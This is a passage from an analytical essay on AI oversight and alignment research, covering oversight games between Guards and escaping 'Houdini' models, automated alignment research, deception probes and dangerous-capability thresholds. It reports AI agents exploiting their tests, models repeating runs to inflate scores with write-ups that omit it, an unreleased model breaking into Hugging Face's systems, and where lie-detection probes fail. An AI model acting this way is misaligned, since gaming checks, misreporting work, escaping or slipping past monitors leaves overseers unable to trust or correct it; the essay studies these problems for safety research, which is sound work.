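All three scores come from the same task, so the teacher only has to be weaker at that task. But the student must already have some ability at it for the training to draw out. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two training methods on mathematics and computer code after both had worked on judging chatbot answers. One worked in both areas. The other, which relied heavily on what the student could do before training, worked in mathematics but failed on code, where the student was weaker.

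Developers can't measure the gap recovered in the domains where they most need the method, because they don't have the correct answers needed to calculate a ceiling there. If one ability lay behind all of a model's skills, success in mathematics would be some reason to expect success elsewhere. Without such an ability, developers would need evidence that the new domain resembles the ones they have tested.

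### Oversight as a contest

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They give each player an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, so that the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *H* and *G* are the two players' ratings. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%. A Guard that is 100 points ahead wins about 64%.

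These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and flatten again once the model has nothing left to learn. They found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game with a perfect strategy, then tried four games that resemble oversight more closely.

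| Game | How the Guard wins | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success when Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | The judge improves and the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini improves a lot and the inspector hardly at all | 10.0% |
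| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The monitor improves and the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the 14 models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of only 274 points. Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to misbehave, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out.

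Backdoor Code shows that a single game can involve separate skills. More generally capable Houdinis were better at programming but not at concealment. They won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the inspector was just as likely to spot a working backdoor whether a strong or a weak model had written it.

Suppose that a judge is 100 points ahead of a system at checking accounts and 900 points behind it at biology, which puts the judge 400 points behind on average. With that average, the formula would give the judge a 9% chance of winning a contest in either subject. But the judge would win 64% of contests in accounting and 0.6% in biology. If the two subjects came up equally often, it would win about 32% overall, more than three times the prediction. If all the system's misconduct was in biology, though, the judge would provide almost no oversight.

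Engels and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving models separate ratings for each game. They need general ability only to predict how stronger models will do, and even this doesn't require a single underlying ability. Chatbot Arena ratings could predict skill at Mafia just because companies with bigger budgets improve all their models' skills at once. The prediction would fail if companies began to specialise, and nobody could foresee that failure from a curve fitted to earlier models.

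### Chains of overseers

A trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and worked out how many steps give the best chance of success. The estimates in the table already assume that number of steps.

For example, suppose the game gives the Guard a 400-point lead over a Houdini with the same general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. The Houdini to be overseen is 800 points ahead of the Guard in general ability. In a single step, the Guard is therefore 400 points behind in the game and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every Guard is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time. With eight steps, the chance falls to 27% because there are more opportunities to fail.

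To build a chain like this, developers have to put the models in order of ability. An uneven model might be better than its overseer at programming and worse at biology, so it would be the next link in a programming chain but not in a biology chain. Developers could build a separate chain for each domain, but that would take more work. They would also have to test a model's honesty again before moving it from one chain to another.

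### Why "human-level researcher" is the wrong unit

A more ambitious plan is to have AI do alignment research as well as help with supervision. In 2023 OpenAI said it wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would help evaluate and oversee more capable models. Developers could then run many copies of it.

Research includes choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, interpreting results and judging other people's work. A model can be far better than people at some of these and far worse at others. If "human-level" means matching people at all of them, AI may be doing most of the research long before it qualifies. If it means matching people on average, a model that is brilliant at programming but can't tell a useful project from a pointless one might qualify.

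Running more copies of an AI doesn't remove a weakness they all share. Wen and colleagues ran nine AI agents in parallel on the same alignment problem. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, such as having a model train on its own answers. They made faster progress when the researchers gave each one a different starting point.

It would be more useful to ask, for each kind of research task, how often AI succeeds and how much work it takes to check the result. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, and an AI succeeds at such projects 30% of the time. If checking each attempt takes two hours, the researcher spends about seven hours for each success. If the AI is just as able but checking takes 20 hours, the researcher spends about 67 hours for each success, longer than the project would take without AI.

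### Research with a clear score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments when they don't have to write the code. The model describes an experiment, and a second model, the same one for every participant, programs and runs it. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

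The main measure is how efficiently a participant uses computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multipliers of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only about every 15 months.

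The multiplier of 2.3 is an average over tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model is 2.3 times as good as an expert in general. Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Because they use the geometric mean, a model with a multiplier of 10 on half the tasks and 0.53 on the other half would also average 2.3, despite being less efficient than the expert on the second half.

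Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' solutions either, most of which combined known methods. The test therefore doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts on projects of this length. The strongest experts were better at telling whether an improvement was real. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

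A clear score doesn't guarantee success at invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

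Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. They wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up didn't mention it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably memorized the human method during training, scored highest but still fell short of the original human method. The test covered only one invention, so the exact percentages may not mean much. The misleading write-ups matter more for oversight because they require a person to check every result.

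### Research without a clear score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. One question, on alignment, was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments.

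The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the alignment paper got 2 and the other got 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It did find one result that might interest alignment researchers. Training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make the model broadly misaligned.

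The graders assessed only two papers and knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Better models have come out since, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, which would help oversight. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

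### An alignment problem that AI nearly solved

AI agents have done much better on an alignment problem where results can be scored. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic asked their nine agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, to find better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

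The comparison favored the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, while the two researchers only adjusted existing ones. The agents could also check their score on the test data as often as they liked, which makes it easy to find a method that suits that particular test. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it hadn't drawn out enough of what the larger model knew.

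The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of such research is now designing tests that agents can't exploit. This is also an oversight problem, and automated research has made it more urgent.

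### Is alignment research harder to check?

If AI is best at research that is easy to check, it may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Suppose AI makes the easily checked part of research 20 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. If that part is 80% of capability research but only 40% of alignment research, capability research would go 1/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 4.2, times as fast, and alignment research about 1.6 times as fast.

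Poor checks also let more mistakes through. Suppose AI produces 100 findings, ten of them correct, and reviewers accept nine of the correct ones. If they also accept 2% of the wrong findings, about two mistakes get through. If they accept 20%, 18 mistakes get through, and two-thirds of the accepted findings are false. More AI labour wouldn't change these proportions.

Even experienced researchers find safety research hard to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. At first, the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed their disagreements and when only their most confident judgements were included. Baig and colleagues then built a test from the 92 clearest pairs of proposals, and they estimate that a human researcher would agree with its answers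 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model they tested, scored 60%, and Claude Opus 5 did little better than chance.

Opus 5 did well when it had a score to work towards. On four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, it had a multiplier of 1.12, about level with the best experts. This is an unusually direct sign that being good at one part of research needn't make a model good at another, although both results are imprecise. The figures in *TASTE* could be off by about ten percentage points either way. According to a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, it is uncertain how well judgement will carry over from checkable problems to uncheckable ones, in both safety and capability research.

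Baig and colleagues tested only safety proposals, so none of this shows that capability research is easier to judge in general. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on the same four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be chance, and the experts had always worked with a score. Still, the result suggests that capability research also becomes harder to automate without a clear measure of success.

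Both fields contain problems with a good score and problems without one. Weak-to-strong training is an alignment problem with a score, while the rejected paper about unfamiliar data shows that open-ended questions are also hard outside alignment. Alignment probably has the larger share of problems without a score. Baig and colleagues mention forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and detecting deception, which requires researchers to know what a model believes and intends. An honest model and a successful liar could get the same score on a test based only on behaviour. So the worry seems reasonable, but nobody has measured how much the fields differ.

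### The case for starting early

Toner argues that if AI's abilities stay uneven, alignment research could end up among the things it does badly. Safety researchers could wait for better models to automate their work only if AI were going to improve evenly. She therefore wants people to work hard now on automating alignment research and on using AI to defend against biological and cyber attacks, in the hope that AI becomes good at these tasks. She also expects people to remain useful alongside uneven AI, which she thinks is probably a good sign for AI control, the attempt to constrain and monitor models that may not be aligned.

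Her argument assumes that effort spent on one skill improves that skill in particular. That would be true in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each ability takes separate work. In a "deep" world, waiting would do less harm because the next general improvement would make models better at alignment research anyway. The evidence doesn't settle which world we are in, but waiting in a contingent world would be a worse mistake than starting early in a deep one, because it could leave alignment research years behind rather than waste some money.

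Early effort carries other risks. If developers trained models to match researchers' preferences about proposals, the models might learn to write proposals that merely sound convincing. If developers concentrated on alignment problems that can be scored, they might neglect the ones that matter most. Better research judgement could also speed up capability research, especially in a deep world, where any improvement spreads. This side effect would be smaller in a contingent world, which is also where alignment research most needs early effort.

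## Does interpretability depend on general intelligence?

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside models, hoping to find differences that the models' answers don't show, such as those between an honest model and a successful liar.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model consists of layers of artificial neurons, and most neurons serve several unrelated functions. This may be because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's activity (roughly, combinations of neurons) that represent a concept, such as Texas. A circuit is a chain of features that computes an answer.

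*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Without an intervention like this, they couldn't have been sure that the Texas features affected the answer.

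The technique is still limited. Researchers trace circuits in a more readable but imperfect copy of the model. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the best copy of a small test model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time, on a sample that left out easy predictions. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt is only tens of words long.

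None of these steps assumes that the model is or will become generally intelligent. Ameisen and colleagues used the same method on the small test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and earlier researchers had found circuits in networks that only process images. Generality matters when researchers want to apply findings from one domain to another, because that only works if the two domains share mechanisms.

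### What models share between tasks

Some of the best evidence for shared features comes from comparing languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The replacement features had to be set to about six times their natural strength to work, so this account of the model is approximate.

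Larger models also seem to share more of their features between languages. The shared proportion in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) also found very similar features across languages in models trained on different language mixtures, with language-specific processing in the later layers.

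Arithmetic looks more piecemeal. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes it as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a separate rule. One neuron favours results from 4 to 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two parallel ways. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Even a small skill can have parts that differ in how widely they apply. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how models close one, two, three or four brackets, and found that a single neuron could help with at most two of these cases.

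But a skill made of separate rules can share those rules with other skills. The feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model reads tables of astronomical measurements and academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The shared rules resemble the "bonds" in Thomson's theory of human intelligence.

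*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a more pessimistic hypothesis, called "fractured entangled representation". A network is fractured if it stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several disconnected places, and entangled if these fragments interfere with unrelated functions. Suppose a model uses one copy of a tax rule in conversation and another in spreadsheets. A researcher who corrected the first copy would leave the second wrong, and might also damage the model's spelling.

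Ordinary tests might never reveal this, because two networks can give the same outputs and still respond differently to an intervention (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025). The hypothesis came from observations in neuroevolution, where researchers breed networks by selection, so it isn't clear how much of it applies to large language models. The addition feature shows that at least some of their knowledge isn't fractured.

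### Do deception probes transfer?

Deception would be the most useful thing to detect for safety. Researchers often try to detect it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about a model from its internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes began as a way to find what information a network contains and have since become safety monitors, partly because they use less compute than a second model that processes all of the first one's output.

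The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. Each instruction was followed by a simple factual statement presented as the model's own answer. The early results were encouraging, with scores above 0.96 for detecting concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. But when Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same method on Google's Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers.

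| Probe | Score on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe | 0.721 on average |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on the dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, and one case suggests how this can happen. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson had instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

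Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the model had been told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against its instructions.

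A probe trained on all of these at once did well on all of them. The model therefore has a general signal of truthfulness, but a probe trained on one kind of example may not find it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller Llama model. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading. When they restricted it to 8–15 well-chosen directions in the model's activity, it did almost as well as a probe trained on the reports themselves.

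They needed labelled examples from the new setting to choose those directions. When they had none, they asked a language model to judge which directions looked general enough to transfer. This raised the score on the reports to 0.881, but the score on deliberate underperformance rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

### Are the directions really different?

Other studies found very little sharing. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones on seven sets of questions. Probes transferred among tests of factual recall, but mostly failed between these and mathematics or biology. Training on a mixture of the other tasks didn't solve this. The probes' directions were also nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities close to 0 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). *Do Hidden States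 Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that in five models, no pair of tasks had a similarity above 0.31.

Ying and colleagues object that cosine similarity gives too much weight to directions in which the model's activity hardly varies. Suppose two probes use three dimensions, with weights of (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. But if activity has a variance of 1 in the first dimension and only 0.01 in the other two, the second and third weights have little effect on the probes' outputs. Weighting each dimension by its variance raises the similarity to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.01), or about 0.92. In Ying and colleagues' data, a measure of this kind accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

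This weakens the evidence from geometry, but it doesn't explain why Azizian and colleagues' probes failed on new tasks. Part of the reason may be that the probes were meant to detect mistakes rather than lies. A model can be wrong without lying, so it could have a general signal for saying what it believes to be false but none for being mistaken.

The subject of a lie seems to matter less for lie detection than the kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie probe between geography, science and history, although the probe may only have recognised wording that all the prompts shared. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of facts explained 2.5% of the variation in their performance, while the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6%. So we couldn't predict where a model's lie detector will fail from the model's strengths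 in different subjects.

### The cost of separate detectors

Natarajan and colleagues distinguish 16 types of deception, including bluffs, forgeries and partial truths. Each version of a model needs its own probes because, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) explains, a probe is tied to the internal activity of one version. If a developer releases four versions a year and needs separate probes for each type of deception in conversation and in agent work, it needs 16 × 2 × 4 = 128 probes a year.

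The real number could be much smaller. When Natarajan and colleagues compared their probes' scores, the 16 types fell into four groups, which would reduce the total to 32. A probe trained on all known types at once, like the one Ying and colleagues built, would reduce it to eight. But they warn that new types could still get past such a probe, and that "coverage is never guaranteed".

More probes also mean more false alarms. If each of 16 probes wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, independently of the others, about 15% of honest answers (1 − 0.99¹⁶) will set off at least one probe. With 100,000 honest answers a day, that is about 15,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for a single probe. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could wrongly flag only about 1 honest answer in 1,600. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) acknowledges that real monitoring needs strict limits on false alarms, and the AUROC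 doesn't show how well probes perform under those limits.

Every new detector also needs examples, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers can easily get a model to lie by instructing it to, but the result may not resemble a model lying for reasons of its own.

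Researchers can search for features and circuits in the same way even if there is no unified general ability, but they need to test the detectors built on that work for each kind of deception, and often rebuild them. A unified general ability might not help much with this, since a detector that catches one kind of lying can miss another in the same model, even though the model is capable of both.

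### Looking for the general factor inside a model

Interpretability could also help determine whether the general factor in benchmark scores corresponds to anything inside the models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes a statistical factor, which might come only from shared training data, from a mechanistic one, which would come from a shared process of inference, and benchmark scores are consistent with either.

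A more direct test would be to find one set of components, alter it, and measure performance on unrelated tasks. If performance changed across those tasks, the general factor would have a mechanism. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes a similar test for languages. Researchers switch off neurons that several languages share, then neurons that only one language uses, and compare how much performance drops.

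Showing that damage to the components harms many skills wouldn't be enough to explain the general factor, which describes differences between models. Any model will fail at everything if it can't read the question, but that doesn't explain why some models are more capable than others. Researchers would also need to show that the components work better in more capable models, or that strengthening them improves many skills.

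Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) have come closest to this test so far, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, altered them, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

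| Domain of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy within the domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is evidence for a few broad abilities rather than a single one. Arithmetic, logic and computer code, all part of formal reasoning, shared many neurons, so the mechanisms weren't specific to single tasks either. The much weaker GPT-2 separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

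The way Han and colleagues chose the neurons could have hidden a general mechanism, though. They compared pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each neuron by

(activity on the first problem − activity on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron.

Suppose the answer has a sensitivity of 1 to each of two neurons. If the first neuron's activity is 5 on one problem and 2 on the other, it scores 3. If the second neuron's activity is 9 on both, it scores 0, even if the model can't do arithmetic without it. A general mechanism might consist of components that help in the same way with every problem, and this method would tend to miss them.

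Han and colleagues also labelled some neurons as "shared" because they mattered in two or more domains, but their main experiments altered the neurons for one task at a time. The obvious next step is to alter the shared neurons together. Researchers could choose them using half of the tasks, test the effect on the other half, and compare it with the effect of altering the same number of equally active neurons chosen at random. They could then strengthen the shared neurons, and check whether models that score higher on the general factor have more developed components of this kind. They could also test the "emergent mental workspace" that Anthropic has since reported finding in Claude. Nobody seems to have run the full test on either the shared neurons or the workspace.

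If strengthening one small set of components made a weak model better at both arithmetic and judging people's motives, and strengthening a random set did not, it would be hard to argue that the general factor only summarises separate skills. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a general mechanism might be spread across too many neurons for this kind of search to find.

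## Can tests for dangerous capabilities do without AGI?

Nobody knows yet whether AI models contain a general mechanism, but companies still have to decide which models are safe to release. Most leading developers test for particular dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as an element these policies share. These are levels of skill at which a model could cause severe harm unless its developer adds protections.

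### Named dangers

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage). The harm must also be something people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to undo.

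Each capability has two thresholds. In biology, a model is "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has adequate safeguards, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development too.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google starts with a harm and identifies the main ways a model could cause it, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to flag a model that might cross the actual threshold before its next full assessment.

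Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has thresholds, but its commitments about them are weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

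| Company | Dangers with thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |

None of these companies has to decide whether a model is an AGI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The strictest safeguards were for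 cybersecurity, where the model's rating was highest.

### Ruling a danger out

If a model breaks into well-protected systems during a test, it has that capability, whatever else it can or can't do. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more capability.

For Critical biology, the direct test would be to see whether the model could create a new pathogen, which nobody should try. OpenAI uses safer tasks as proxies, or stand-ins, for the ability to design one. Three of them ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments:

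| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used as a gene carrier assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra also fell short on a fourth test, so OpenAI concluded that it wasn't Critical in biology. OpenAI reasons that designing a pathogen is a bottleneck, so a model that can't do it can't reach the threshold, however good it is at everything else. This reasoning can hold even if abilities in general don't rise together, but only if the four tests track the design skill and the model can't get round its weakness, for example by using a specialised design tool. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds are preliminary. It based two of them on internal discussions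 and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI also uses its biology tests to rate models in chemistry, because biological weapons could do more harm. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it is not evidence that a model weak in biology is also weak in chemistry.

The results show that one skill can improve without another. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose from High to Critical, while the score for virus assembly didn't change. Even tests of very similar skills gave different results. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares models with experts at about the 80th percentile on fixing laboratory procedures. If refusals count as correct answers, Astra beat them on virology (63% against 31%) and on procedures that aren't available online (63% against 36%). But it scored 45% on published procedures, where the experts scored 54%. A developer who had used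 only the test on published procedures would have put Astra below the threshold.

### How often a proxy test misses

Suppose a developer can't afford to give every model the full test for a dangerous skill, so it uses a cheap proxy test to decide which models need the full test. Suppose also that the skill and the proxy score both follow a bell curve, and that each is measured in standard deviations from the average model. If their correlation is *r*, models with skill *s* will have an average proxy score of *r* × *s*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) around that average.

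Suppose a dangerous model has a skill of 2 and the developer gives the full test only to models that score above 1 on the proxy. With a correlation of 0.9, the dangerous model scores 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so about 3% of the time it scores below 1 and doesn't get the full test. With a correlation of 0.5, it scores 1.0 on average, which is the cutoff, so the proxy misses it half the time.

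The developer could catch more dangerous models by lowering the cutoff, but would then have to run more full tests:

| Correlation | Dangerous models missed with a cutoff of 1 | Cutoff needed to miss only 3% | Share of all models that then need the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | 1.0 | 16% |
| 0.73 | 25% | 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.6 | 72% |

I included 0.73 because it is the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks. Psychologists would consider that correlation very high, but a quarter of these dangerous models would still go undetected.

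The correlation among the newest models could be lower still. Studies of benchmarks usually mix old and new models, but a developer is comparing models that are all near the frontier. If their proxy scores vary only a third as much as those of the whole group, a correlation of 0.9 falls to

0.9 × ⅓ / √(1 − 0.81 + 0.81/9) ≈ 0.57.

Using several proxies helps. With a correlation of 0.5, four tests whose errors are independent would all miss the dangerous model only 6% of the time. But a model with average skill would score above 1 on at least one of them 41% of the time, so the developer would run many unnecessary full tests. The errors also might not be independent. OpenAI's four tests for Critical biology all involve predicting experimental results, so a model that was bad at this but good at inventing new approaches could do badly on all of them.

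Developers can't safely run the full test for the most dangerous skills, so they can't measure how well a proxy test correlates with it. They can argue that the proxy uses the same steps as the real task, but they can't reliably estimate how often the proxy fails.

### Deciding when to test

Developers also rely on general measures to decide which models to test. When Google updates a model it has already assessed, it decides whether a new assessment is needed based partly on the model's size and performance on general benchmarks. It may also run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

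OpenAI introduced a similar trigger after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* requires monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for all models "of Sol capability or higher". This ranks models on a single scale, so the rule might not cover a model that was worse than Sol overall but better at escaping from test environments. OpenAI partly covers this case with a second rule, which applies its strictest security to all cyber-related work, whichever model is involved.

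These triggers work as long as dangerous skills rise when the general measure does. That could happen even in a "contingent" world, where developers improve separate skills at the same time. The triggers become unreliable when a developer specialises. Google's quick danger tests are a sensible backup because they could reveal a new skill in a model whose general scores had hardly changed.

Some laws use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a trigger. Regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and it correlates strongly with capabilities. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two years. A fixed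 trigger would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models, even if all abilities rose together perfectly.

### The floor and the spikes

Under their safety policies, companies look for spikes in capability, such as unusual skill in hacking. Morris and colleagues propose tracking the capability floor as well, because they expect a higher floor to make new spikes more likely. They would still track spikes, since a spike could be unexpected if only the floor were tracked.

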